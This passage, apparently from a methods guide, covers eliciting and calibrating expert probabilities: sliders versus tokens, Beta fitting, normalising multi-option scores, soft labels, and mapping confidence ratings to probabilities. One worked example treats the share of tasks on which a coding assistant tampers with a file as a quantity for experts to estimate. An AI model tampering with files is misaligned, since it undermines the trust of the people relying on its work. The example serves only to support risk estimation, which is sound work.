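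Hu and Simmons (2024), in *Different methods elicit different belief distributions*, compared the token-based Distribution Builder with sliders in ten studies with 14,553 people. The Distribution Builder gave more accurate distributions, except that results were mixed when the true distribution had most of its weight at the low end and a long tail to the right. Slider users were more likely to start with the lowest bins and put too much into them. That would explain the exception, because this habit does less harm when most of the weight belongs in the low bins.

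Tokens also do better than direct questions about a distribution. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, showed 619 people 100 numbers between 1 and 10, for 0.6 seconds each. The numbers stood for balls drawn from a very large bag, and participants predicted a new draw of 100. One group placed 100 virtual balls in ten bins. Other groups answered questions about the mean, a range, or the value of a particular ball, such as the 11th or 90th, if all 100 were ordered from lowest to highest.

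When people directly stated the values of particular balls, they were off by 2.09 units on average, compared with 0.94 when the researchers read the same values off the distributions that people had built. Ranges that should have covered 80% of the balls covered about 82% on average when they came from built distributions, but only 48% to 65% when people stated them directly. The order in which the numbers appeared, which should not matter, shifted the direct answers by 1.2 units and the built distributions by 0.4.

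Confusion caused part of the trouble with the direct questions. About 60% of the people who answered them gave a lower value for a ball further up the line, which is impossible. After the researchers excluded these people, the remaining individual answers still had errors 26% larger than those from the tokens, but the group averages were equally accurate. A study that only needs the average of a large crowd could therefore use direct questions and exclude people who give impossible answers. At the same rate of exclusion, a study with eight experts would lose about five of them, which is too many.

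### From an interval to a Beta distribution

A best estimate and a range take seconds to enter, but researchers usually need a full distribution, for example to combine several experts' answers. For a quantity between 0% and 100%, the usual choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, α and β. An expert with no idea about the percentage starts with α = β = 1, which gives a flat line. Each "yes" she observes adds 1 to α and each "no" adds 1 to β, so the curve becomes narrower as she learns more.

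Kim, Kayongo and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data*, built a slider that turns an interval into such a curve. The user types a best estimate, and a bar with two handles appears around it. She drags either handle until the bar's width matches her uncertainty. The software moves the other handle so that the two always enclose 95% of a Beta distribution that peaks at the best estimate. The software also displays the answer in words, for example that the percentage is almost certainly between 15% and 33% and most likely around 23%.

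To find the curve, write ω for the best estimate and κ for the sum α + β, which measures how concentrated the belief is. A Beta distribution with its peak at ω has

α = ω(κ − 2) + 1 and β = (1 − ω)(κ − 2) + 1.

The only unknown is κ, so a computer can try different values until the 95% interval is as wide as the one the user chose. For a best estimate of 23% and an interval from 15% to 33%, κ is about 84, which gives α ≈ 20 and β ≈ 64. Someone who started with no idea and then saw 19 "yes" answers in 82 cases would hold the same belief. If the interval ran from 11% to 41%, κ would be about 30, and the belief would be equivalent to having seen only 28 cases.

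If the 23% is the share of tasks on which the coding assistant tampers with a file, the probability that it tampers on one randomly drawn task is the mean of the distribution, α/κ, or 23.6%, not the peak of the curve. The gap between the mean and the peak is larger for rare events. With κ at 30, a best estimate of 2% gives a mean of 5.2%.

The result also depends heavily on what the expert thinks the interval means. If she intended the range from 15% to 33% to contain 80% of her probability, κ should be about 36, and an analyst who assumes 95% will make her look more than twice as well informed as she is. The instructions should therefore state the percentage and explain it with an example. Even then, the ranges may be too narrow, as they were when Goldstein and Rothschild asked for them directly. A single-peaked curve also cannot represent an expert who thinks the assistant will tamper either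 almost never or almost always.

*Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2026) asks for the expected percentage on one slider and the uncertainty about it on another, while a graph shows the resulting Beta curve. This avoids the confusion between peak and mean. Researchers can also fit a Beta distribution to tokens. If the tokens have mean m and variance v, then κ = m(1 − m)/v − 1, α = mκ and β = (1 − m)κ.

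It is unclear how much the choice between these methods matters. Kim, Walls and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization*, asked 800 people to state their beliefs about a percentage before and after seeing survey data, using one of four formats. In two formats, people gave several possible values one at a time. In another, they gave a best estimate and the probability of a range around it, and in the fourth they placed tokens in bins. The format had no consistent effect on how closely people followed Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs given new data. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the formats recorded people's beliefs faithfully. Of the 200 people who used tokens, 110 arranged them in a roughly symmetrical heap across more than three bins, perhaps because they thought a distribution should look like that.

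### The slider's starting position

When a slider's handle is already on the scale, its starting position can affect people's answers. *Where Should I Start?* reports four web survey experiments with between 490 and 3,744 people. On a 101-point scale, the handle started at 25, 50, 75 or 100, and in each case significantly more people chose the starting value as their answer. On scales with 7 or 21 points, the starting value had no consistent effect. Maineri, Bison and Luijkx (2021), in *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys*, also found that the starting position affected answers in two large surveys of Italian students.

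The handle's starting position can also affect people who move it. In the six main experiments of *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments*, people who dragged a slider gave answers closer to the starting point than people who clicked a button, probably because they considered each value as they dragged the handle past it. The effect disappeared when slider users clicked directly on their answer instead of dragging the handle.

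A spike at the slider's starting value is the first sign that some experts may not have moved it. A log of clicks is more informative because it distinguishes an expert who chose 50% from one who never touched the slider. Starting at 0% is a particular problem without a log. In the study of dog X-rays, nobody could tell whether the radiologist had skipped a finding or confidently ruled it out.

The usual remedy is a slider that shows no handle until the expert clicks on the line. *Visual Decoding Operators* (Long, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used one as a precaution in an experiment on reading charts. With this design, an untouched question stays blank and the first answer comes from a click, which the experiments on dragging suggest is safer. Organisers who have to show a handle can start it at a random position for each question and check whether the answers vary with that position.

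Choosing an entry format is harder when a study asks people for a second answer. Gonzalez-Fernandez displayed each participant's first distribution as the starting point for the second, which saves work and reminds people what they said. But if people stay too close to that starting point, they will seem to have changed their minds less than they did. A blank scale with the first answer printed beside it would still remind them, without giving them a preset answer to adjust, although the printed number may also draw their answers toward it.

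### Rounding, and 50% as "I don't know"

Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, notes that answers to probability questions cluster at multiples of 5 and 10. Most of the probabilities from the two cancer specialists were also multiples of 5%. A histogram of the reports has tall bars at 60%, 70% and 80% and almost nothing at 67%.

Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points worsens the expected Brier score only slightly, by at most 0.05², or 0.0025. Rounding matters more when a researcher is looking for small changes, as in studies of explanations, and a great deal when an expert rounds 2% down to 0%.

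It seems better to show experts the number beside the slider than to hide it. Hiding it can make the answers look smoother, since Maineri and colleagues found more rounded scores when people could see the number. But an expert who feels "about 70%" and happens to stop at 68% gives no more information than if she had said 70%. Gouret argues that when people round coarsely, only a wide interval is a meaningful answer. It therefore seems better to treat a report of 70% as anything from 65% to 75% and check whether the study's conclusion holds across that range.

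A spike at 50% can have a different cause. People often say "fifty-fifty" to mean "who knows?", and Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, point out that open questions about probability have sometimes produced too many answers of exactly 50%. Ordinary rounding would also produce more answers of 40% and 60%, so if 50% is far more common than either, rounding is probably not the only cause. Outcomes provide a second check. If only 7% of the findings that radiologists rate at 50% are present, and 7% is the base rate, the radiologists probably meant that they had no idea. Payment can also lead people to answer 50%, as the experiment in Pittsburgh showed, so ignorance may not explain the whole spike.

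Bruine de Bruin and colleagues spread the excess 50% answers over other probabilities during analysis. This can correct the distribution of answers for a group, but it cannot recover what any one expert believed. Common advice is to prevent the problem by offering an "I cannot judge" button, or by asking everyone who enters 50% whether they think both outcomes are equally likely or are simply unsure. However, experts will use the button on the hardest questions, so their scores on the remaining ones will look too good.

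### Very small and very large probabilities

An expert using a slider with 1% steps cannot enter a value between 0% and 1%. If the coding assistant runs 10,000 tasks a month, a 1% chance of tampering on each means about 100 incidents and a 0.1% chance means about ten, but the expert cannot tell the organisers which she expects. Van der Gaag and colleagues acknowledge that their scale also had hardly any room for values close to 0 or 1. Their doctors said they never wanted to give such extreme answers, but an engineer who assesses rare failures probably would.

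When a scale is too coarse for small probabilities, reports cluster at the lowest available values, often from experts whose written comments show that they disagree. Organisers can let experts type a decimal or complete the phrase "1 in ___", or use a scale on which each step is ten times the last. They can also ask a second question of anyone who answers below 5% or above 95%. All of this is common advice, but none of the experiments in this section tested it.

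### Matching the format to the task

| Task | Suggested format | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| One probability, not extreme | Slider with no handle until the first click, or a typed number | Experiments show the pull of the starting position; the blank slider itself is mostly common advice |
| One very small or very large probability | Typed decimal, or "1 in ___" | Common advice |
| Up to about seven options | One slider per option, with a running total | Crosetto and de Haan found sliders as accurate as a drawn curve with seven bins; the running total is common advice |
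| Hundreds of probabilities | Short text beside a scale with words and numbers | Van der Gaag and colleagues measured its speed with two doctors, but did not compare its accuracy with other formats |
| A distribution over about ten ranges | Tokens in bins | Hu and Simmons found tokens mostly more accurate than sliders; Goldstein and Rothschild found them more accurate than direct questions |
| A distribution over 15 ranges or more | Drawn curve | Crosetto and de Haan measured an advantage in copying tasks |
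| An uncertain percentage, with little time | Best estimate and a 95% interval | Convenience; people often state ranges that are too narrow |

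## Turning scores for several options into one distribution

Suppose an expert predicts whether an AI model will answer A, B or C to a multiple-choice question, and sets three separate sliders to 80, 50 and 20. The scores add up to 150, not 100, so they can't be a single set of probabilities. People usually divide each score by the total, but this is correct only if at most one option can be true.

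### Can more than one option be true?

A chest X-ray can show pneumonia, fluid around a lung and a broken rib all at once, so a radiologist's probabilities for these findings don't have to add up to 100%. If she gives them 80%, 50% and 20%, each number should stay as it is, because each answers a separate yes-or-no question. Dividing by the total of 150% would record her 80% for pneumonia as 53%, and make her look underconfident even if she is well calibrated.

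Organisers can check this by asking, for each pair of options, whether both could be true of the same case. The answer may vary within a single study. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people online to describe birds in photographs. Each person saw two birds and answered 28 questions about each, covering features such as eye colour and beak shape, for a total of 4,984 answers. For each question, participants ticked the values that seemed plausible and dragged a bar between 0 and 100 for each.

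Most people's totals averaged about 100, but a significant number consistently went over. Totals for eye colour stayed close to 100, while those for the colour of the upper parts varied much more. A bird's back can be both brown and white, so someone who gives 100 to each colour is right, and dividing by 200 would wrongly reduce each to 50%. The researchers suspected that overconfidence also played a part. The bars may have contributed too, because they started at 50, and anyone who ticked three values without moving the bars had a total of 150.

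A list of exclusive options should also be complete. If the model can refuse to answer, the list needs a fourth option for refusals. Without it, dividing each score by the total spreads any probability the expert had reserved for a refusal across A, B and C.

### Dividing by the total

For options that are exclusive and complete, write s₁, s₂ and so on for the scores. The probability of option i is then

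pᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

Normalisation divides each option's score by the total of all the scores, so that the results sum to 1. If an expert gives options A, B and C scores of 80, 50 and 20, the total is 150 and the probabilities are 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133. The ratios between the options stay the same, so the expert still considers A 1.6 times as likely as B.

Dividing each score by the total discards the total, which may have been informative. The expert may have misunderstood the task and thought that the model could give several answers. She may have used the slider to rate how sensible each answer looked, in which case her 80 was not a probability. Or she may believe that A has an 80% chance and have scored B and C too high. In that case 53% badly understates her probability for A, and someone who planned to act on any probability above 60% would now decide not to act.

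Scores of 8, 5 and 2 also give 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, but an expert who enters them on a percentage scale has probably misread the scale. Analysts should therefore keep the raw scores and report how many totals differed from 100 and by how much, although a total of 99 or 101 is just rounding.

### Why separate judgements add up to more than 100%

Doctors make this error too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these must happen, so the averages should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%.

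Each physician saw only one outcome, so nobody could have noticed the problem. But totals also go wrong when one person judges everything. In *Probabilistic reasoning and clinical decision-making* (2003), 84 doctors estimated the probability of every diagnosis that might explain a patient's chest pain. Their totals ran from 44% to 290%, with a mean of 137%, and 65% of the doctors exceeded 100%. (A patient can have two conditions at once, so some of the excess may be legitimate.)

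*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes an explanation for why probabilities judged separately for several options can add up to more than 100%. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and give a possibility more weight when the description mentions it. Someone judging option A weighs the evidence for A against the evidence for "everything else", and tends to underrate the possibilities that "everything else" leaves unnamed. Suppose A, B and C are equally well supported, and each gets a weight of 1 when named. If B and C together get a weight of only 1.5 when unnamed, A seems to have a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. B and C also get 40% each when judged this way, so the total is 120%.

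When there are only two options, naming both leaves out no possibilities, so the theory predicts that their judged probabilities will add up to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this by asking 149 medical students about the same heart patient. Half judged the probability that he would survive his stay in hospital, and half judged the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. This is evidence against the simpler idea that people overestimate whatever they are asked about.

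*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains the same pattern with random error alone. In its model, people estimate a probability by recalling past cases, and now and then they miscount one. If the chance of miscounting a case is d, an event with probability p gets an average estimate of

(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = p + d(1 − 2p).

This pushes small probabilities up and large ones down. The estimates for n exclusive options add up to 1 + (n − 2)d, which is 1 for two options and grows by d with each option added.

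How well normalisation works depends on which of the two explanations is right. Suppose the true probabilities are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and people miscount one case in ten. Their estimates will average 66%, 18%, 18% and 18%, which add up to 120%. Dividing by 1.2 gives 55%, 15%, 15% and 15%, which add up to 100%. But the distribution is still much too flat, because miscounting lowered the likely option and raised the unlikely ones, while division reduces them all by the same proportion.

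Neither account fits all the evidence. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (Idson, Krantz and colleagues, 2001) reports totals both above and below 100% for two options, where both accounts predict 100% on average. An analyst therefore cannot assume that the total will exceed 100%, or that the cause of any excess is known.

### How the list changes the answers

Even when probabilities must add up to 100%, they can depend on which options are listed. Redelmeier and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. They told every doctor that she had only one condition and that the probabilities should add up to 100%. Half the doctors assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also included appendicitis and two other diagnoses.

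"None of the above" on the short list includes the same possibilities as the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" on the long list combined. Doctors gave these possibilities a total probability of 50% on the short list and 69% on the long one. They gave gastroenteritis 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one, for the same patient. A longer list can also affect treatment. When the researchers asked medical students about a woman with fever and headache, 20% recommended a brain scan if the description named only sinusitis as a possible cause, and 32% if it also named four more serious ones.

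One likely reason is that a typical person first divides the probability evenly among the listed options and then adjusts too little for what she knows, as *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* concludes. Someone who knows nothing about options A, B and C would give each a third. If the organisers split B into two versions, she would give each of the four options a quarter, and B's total would rise from a third to a half without any new evidence.

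The wording of a question can have the same effect. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, compared questions like "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" with questions like "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" The first wording suggests two possibilities, yes and no, and the second suggests seven. In one study with 94 people, 49% gave the equal-shares answer (one in seven, for the days of the week) after the second wording, compared with 19% after the first. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans. They found a weaker effect in most scenarios, and no consistent support for it in one judgement question or in a choice between bets.

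A formula applied to one list cannot show what the experts would have said about another. Redelmeier and colleagues advise breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. This is easy for the multiple-choice question because the options are fixed. For a question about why a model failed, organisers could give half the experts a list that splits one cause into two, and see how much that cause's total probability changes. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models each answer as a mixture of the support for the event and a prior belief, aiming to reduce the effect of the split.

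### Softmax, subtraction and asking the expert again

People who work with neural networks may be tempted to use softmax, the function that many networks use to turn raw outputs into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and then divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)].

Another method is to add the same amount to every score, or subtract it, so that the scores total 100. The table applies each method to two sets of scores. In the second set, the expert has ruled out the third option.

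| Method | Scores 80, 50, 20 | Scores 60, 30, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Division by the total | 0.533, 0.333, 0.133 | 0.667, 0.333, 0 |
| Softmax, scores entered as 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.437, 0.324, 0.240 | 0.437, 0.324, 0.240 |
| Softmax, scores entered as 80, 50, 20 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 |
| Equal subtraction or addition | 0.633, 0.333, 0.033 | 0.633, 0.333, 0.033 |

Softmax is a poor choice for percentages. Its results depend on whether the analyst writes 80% as 0.8 or as 80, which should make no difference. It also responds only to the differences between scores, so in the second row an option the expert ruled out gets 24%. Softmax suits scores already on a logarithmic scale. If the analyst first takes the logarithm of each slider score, softmax gives the same result as dividing each score by the total. A scaling factor can improve the results, but someone has to fit it using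 questions with known answers.

If scores of 80, 50 and 20 for options A, B and C are treated as probabilities, equal subtraction lowers Brier's sum of squared errors over all the options by 0.083, whichever option turns out to be true. Division lowers the sum if B or C is true but raises it from 0.330 to 0.347 if A is. However, subtraction can push a small score below zero. The analyst then has to set that score to zero and subtract the remainder from the other options, and the log loss is infinite if the option set to zero turns out to be true. Division never turns a positive score into a zero, and readers can easily follow it, so it is the more practical default when the expert is no longer available.

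If the expert is available, it is better to ask her whether the 80 or the ratio of 80 to 50 was closer to what she meant, because only she can say. If her total is not 100, the screen can show the normalised figures beside her own, with a prompt to check whether they match her view. She may trim whichever number is easiest to change, and the Stanford doctors show that a correct total does not guarantee a stable answer, but she will at least have seen and accepted the final distribution.

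Some software avoids the problem by keeping the total at 100% and shrinking the other options whenever the expert raises one. Wang and Druzdzel (2013, written in 2000), in *User Interface Tools for Navigation in Conditional Probability Tables*, point out that this frustrates an expert who wants to change only some of her numbers. Their program lets her lock the options she has settled. In their test, people using the bar graph were 11% more accurate and 41% faster than people who typed numbers. However, the program starts with equal shares, and they admit that it doesn't clearly show which probabilities the expert has actually entered, so a log of clicks is useful here too.

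### Probability that the expert left out

A total below 100 needs different treatment if the expert has left some options blank. Suppose she gives 60% to the first of five options and 20% to the second, rules out the fifth, and says nothing about the other two. Dividing her scores by 80 would give the third and fourth options zero probability, as if she had ruled them out too, whereas spreading the leftover 20% over them treats her silence as doubt.

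| Method | Distribution | Log loss if the first option is true | Log loss if the third option is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread the leftover | 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0 | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| Rescale | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0, 0 | 0.29 | infinite |

Rescaling earns a somewhat better score when the expert's favourite is right, but it assigns zero probability to two options she never called impossible. Spreading is safer and closer to what she said, although the equal split between the third and fourth options is the analyst's assumption and depends on how the organisers drew up the list. A zero that she entered herself is her own judgement, but analysts sometimes replace such zeros before scoring.

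Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, used this kind of spreading to label images for training classifiers. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as trucks, frogs and dogs. In an earlier version, CIFAR-10H, about 51 people per image had each chosen one class, and each class's share of the votes became its probability. Voting can hide doubt. If everyone is 51% sure that a picture shows a dog and 49% sure that it shows a cat, they will all vote for "dog" and the label will give "dog" a probability of 100%.

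The researchers therefore asked 248 people for probabilities. Each person named the most likely class and its probability, could add a second class with its own probability, and ticked any classes that the image definitely did not show. If someone gave 70% to "truck" and 20% to "automobile", the researchers split the remaining 10% equally among the other classes that person had not ruled out. If the stated probabilities already added up to 100% but other classes had not been ruled out, the researchers still reserved 10% for those classes. They chose this figure because it worked well in trial runs. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10S, contains about six people's answers for each of 1,000 images, most of which the earlier voters had disagreed on.

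The official class was among a person's top two choices 92% of the time. In the other 8% of cases, rescaling the probabilities of the named classes to sum to 100% would have given the official class a probability of zero.

To test whether the labels were useful, the researchers trained three kinds of image classifier on 7,000 images and varied the labels of only 900. The table shows the average loss (lower is better) on other images, measured against the CIFAR-10H vote shares.

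| Labels for the 900 images | Loss |
|---|---|
| The official class only | 2.026 |
| Equal shares for all classes | 1.599 |
| CIFAR-10H: about 51 votes per image | 1.325 |
| CIFAR-10S: about 6 people's probabilities per image | 1.369 |

Six people's probabilities worked about as well as 51 people's votes. With one person per image, probabilities were clearly better than a single vote. But labels that contained no information about the image achieved about two thirds of the same improvement over official labels, so much of the benefit on these difficult pictures came from not training the classifier to be certain. Six sets of probabilities also took roughly twice as long to collect as 51 votes, because a set took a median of 32 seconds and a vote about 1.8.

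The finer details of the labels mattered little. When the classifiers trained on one person's answer at a time, the loss was 1.281 with all the information, 1.287 when the leftover probability went to every remaining class, including those that people had ruled out, and 1.300 when the two named classes got half each. These differences are well within the margin of error. Label smoothing, which automatically takes a little probability from the official class and spreads it evenly, had a higher loss of 1.368. But it did better than the human labels on calibration and resistance to manipulated images, at least when the researchers tested against the CIFAR-10H labels.

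These results measure how well classifiers learn, which is weak evidence about whether the probabilities were right. The researchers also asked participants to consider how 100 other workers would respond, so some of the percentages may be predictions of how those workers would answer.

How analysts spread the leftover probability can matter more in other uses. Collins and colleagues also studied older data in which people had chosen one value for each attribute of a bird and marked it as a guess, probable or definite. They gave these answers to models that identify a bird's attributes first and then its species, which lets a person correct an attribute along the way. Someone who says that a beak is "probably" dagger-shaped may think it could instead be pointed but be certain that it is not rounded. Corrections were substantially less useful to the models when the researchers spread such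 doubts over all the possible values than when they confined them to a few. Asking experts which options they rule out is therefore worthwhile, even though it made little difference for the tiny pictures.

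## Converting confidence ratings into probabilities

In many studies, experts give an answer and then rate their confidence, often from 1 to 5, instead of stating a probability. These ratings are quick to give and need little explanation. To score them, or combine them with other experts' probabilities, an analyst first needs a conversion map, a rule that assigns a probability to each rating. Dividing the rating by five, so that a 4 becomes 80%, is simple but not necessarily accurate.

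### Why 4 out of 5 is not 80%

A rating scale has no unit. An expert is more confident when she enters 4 than when she enters 3, but nobody knows by how much, or whether the step from 4 to 5 is the same size. Two experts who both believe their answer has a 75% chance of being right may enter different ratings if one uses 4 for anything above 70% and the other uses it for anything above 80%. Collins and colleagues warn that even "50%" may not mean the same thing to two people who label images.

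The design of the scale can also change the ratings. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models rated their confidence on scales with different ranges and numbers of steps. Ratings on the usual 0 to 100 scale bunched at round numbers, while ratings on other scales were distributed differently. People may respond differently from models, but fitting a map to a ten-point scale and then applying it to a five-point scale by rescaling the ratings would be risky.

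Dividing a five-point rating by five also ignores the chance of guessing correctly. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked 300 online participants to predict either whether a person had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. After each choice, participants rated their confidence from 1 ("No Confidence") to 5 ("Full Confidence"). Each answer was correct half the time, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, but dividing by five would convert "No Confidence" to a probability of 20%.

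Some ratings do not refer to an event. In one set of conversations used in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind* (Sicilia and Alikhani, 2024), strangers talked by video and then rated how much they liked each other on a seven-point scale. A rating of 6 out of 7 can be converted into a probability only after someone defines an outcome that can be checked against data. The outcome Sicilia and Alikhani chose was whether one person liked the other more than would occur by chance.

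Confidence in an answer is easier to convert, because someone can check whether the answer was right. Suppose a panel makes one prediction for each of 200 tests, saying whether an AI model will pass or fail, and rates its confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Predictions | Correct | Observed rate | Rating divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 15 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
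| 3 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 80 | 56 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| All | 200 | 141 | 0.705 | |

Dividing each rating by five gives a Brier score of 0.230, which is worse than the 0.208 from ignoring the ratings and entering 70.5% every time. This method also gives an infinite log loss, because it converts a rating of 5 to 100%, and 12 of the predictions rated 5 were wrong. Mapping the ratings onto a scale from 50% to 100%, to allow for guessing, gives a slightly worse Brier score of 0.233, because the experts were right only 80% of the time when they entered 5.

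The observed rates are a better starting point, but using them directly would give the least confident predictions the same probability as the most confident ones. The 0.80 for rating 1 comes from only five predictions and is probably due to luck, since someone who is right 60% of the time will get at least four out of five right about one time in three.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher rating never means a lower probability. It merges neighbouring ratings whose observed rates are in the wrong order. Here rating 1 has a higher rate than rating 2, so the analyst merges them, which gives 13 correct out of 20, or 0.65. That is still higher than the 0.60 for rating 3, so the analyst adds rating 3 to the group, which gives 37 correct out of 60, or 0.617. Ratings 4 and 5 are in order and keep their rates of 0.70 and 0.80.

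The result gives ratings 1, 2 and 3 the same probability. This seems reasonable with so few low ratings, although a larger data set might separate them. Isotonic regression does not assume that the steps between ratings are equal, and it needs no formula beyond an average. But if a small group's observed frequency is already in the right order, the method leaves it unchanged, however few ratings it is based on. If the experts had used rating 5 only three times and been right each time, it would have been assigned a probability of 100%, and a single later mistake would make the log loss infinite.

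Estimating a rate near 70% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 80 predictions. Estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 320. Fitting a detailed isotonic map to a scale with five ratings therefore takes several hundred predictions, and more if the experts rarely use some of the ratings.

The assumption that higher ratings mean higher probabilities can also be wrong. Some experts may enter 1 when a case is unusual but they know the answer, or click the first option without reading the scale. If rating 1 still had a success rate of 80% after 500 predictions, the analyst should ask the experts what they meant by it before merging it with other ratings.

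### Shrinking towards the overall rate

Another way to deal with small groups is to pull each observed rate towards the overall rate, and pull hardest where there are few data. For a rating with n predictions, of which k were correct, the estimate is

(k + 10 × 0.705) / (n + 10).

This treats every rating as if the analyst had seen ten more predictions with the average success rate. Rating 1 has only five real predictions, so the ten imaginary ones move it from 0.80 to 11.05/15, or 0.737. Rating 5 moves only to 0.786. Ratings 2, 3 and 4 become 0.642, 0.621 and 0.701.

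Shrinkage works with very little data, since a rating that nobody has used receives the overall rate. It also never produces a probability of exactly 0 or 1, provided the experts got some predictions right and some wrong. The weight of ten is a choice, and the analyst can compare several weights on cases not used in the fitting.

Even after shrinkage, rating 1 has a higher probability than ratings 2, 3 and 4. An analyst who believes the probabilities should rise with the ratings can run isotonic regression first and then shrink the merged groups, which gives 0.629 for ratings 1 to 3, then 0.701 and 0.786.

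### Logistic scaling

Logistic scaling, or Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve through all the ratings:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × rating.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. Choosing a and b to minimize the log loss on the 200 predictions gives a = −0.16 and b = 0.27. Each extra point of confidence multiplies the odds of being right by 1.31, and the probabilities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.527, 0.594, 0.657, 0.715 and 0.767. The first value is close to what guessing would give, though the formula doesn't require that.

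Logistic scaling needs less data than estimating a separate rate for each rating, because it has only two numbers to estimate and every prediction helps to determine the whole curve. Such a curve can also correct the scale of language models' stated confidence without reversing the order of the reports, which *DirEAG* (2026) gives as another reason for using one.

But with only 200 predictions, the standard error of b is about 0.15, so its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.57. The analyst cannot quite rule out that the ratings are unrelated to whether the predictions are correct.

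Much smaller samples can work when the original scores are better. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, corrected the probabilities of image classifiers with a related one-parameter map. For one classifier, using ten labelled images reduced the average calibration error from 5.2 to 3.0 percentage points, and using 5,000 images reduced it no further. The researchers had built in the expectation that such classifiers are overconfident, and the classifiers produced finely graded probabilities, which a panel with a five-point scale does not.

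The curve can also have the wrong shape. It assumes that each step on the scale changes the log-odds by the same amount, and it lowers rating 5 from the observed rate of 0.80 to 0.767, even though that rate comes from 60 predictions. Sicilia and Alikhani used both a logistic curve and a straight line to correct language models' guesses about how certain people in conversations were. The average error was 32 percentage points with the curve and 22 with the line. Their task was different, with probabilities as the target, but the result is a reason to try more than one shape.

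Every method converts a confidence rating into the probability that the expert's answer is right, so 0.70 for a "fail" answer means a 0.30 probability of "pass". If a panel leans towards one outcome, "pass" and "fail" answers need separate conversions.

### A map for each expert

A single map from ratings to probabilities is accurate for each expert only if they all use the scale in the same way. Suppose two experts give a rating of 4 equally often, but when they do, one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%. A shared map converts both experts' 4s to 75%, which looks perfectly calibrated for the panel as a whole but is wrong by 15 percentage points for each expert.

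Fitting every expert separately would solve this if each had answered several hundred questions with known answers, which few will. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It gives expert j her own version of the logistic curve,

ln[p / (1 − p)] = (a + aⱼ) + (b + bⱼ) × rating,

and assumes that the personal adjustments aⱼ and bⱼ come from bell-shaped distributions centred on zero. The model estimates how wide these distributions are from how much the experts differ. An expert with few answers stays close to the panel's curve, and one with many answers can move away from it. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses a model of this form for a related problem, converting machines' confidence scores with a separate offset and slope for each human judge.

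The arithmetic resembles the shrinkage above. If the panel is right 80% of the time at rating 5, and that figure is given the weight of ten answers, an expert who was right in 6 of 10 cases at that rating gets (6 + 8)/20, or 70%. One who was right in 60 of 100 gets (60 + 8)/110, or 62%. A full hierarchical model also estimates the weight from the data. This takes a fair number of experts, because three are too few to estimate how much experts differ. A few dozen questions with known answers for each of ten or more experts seems a sensible minimum, though this is a rule of thumb.

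When nobody knows the right answers, the analyst can only compare each person's answers with other people's. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used 3,221 tweets that annotators had sorted into four categories by the tweet's stance on COVID-19 vaccines, with confidence ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers first assigned the ratings probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 by hand. They had tried several such scales and kept the one that produced the best text classifier, which doesn't show that annotators who entered 1 were right 60% of the time.

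The researchers then adjusted each annotator's figures by how often that person agreed with others. A rating of 4 starts at 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Their formula multiplies these by the odds of the label without the rating, which are 1 to 3 for a one-in-four chance. The result is odds of 3 to 1, or 0.75. If the annotator chooses a label for 80% of the tweets to which a colleague gave it, and for 10% of those to which no colleague did, she is eight times as likely to choose the label when it fits as when it doesn't. The odds then become 24 to 1, or 0.96. Where there were fewer than three relevant tweets, the researchers kept the unadjusted confidence.

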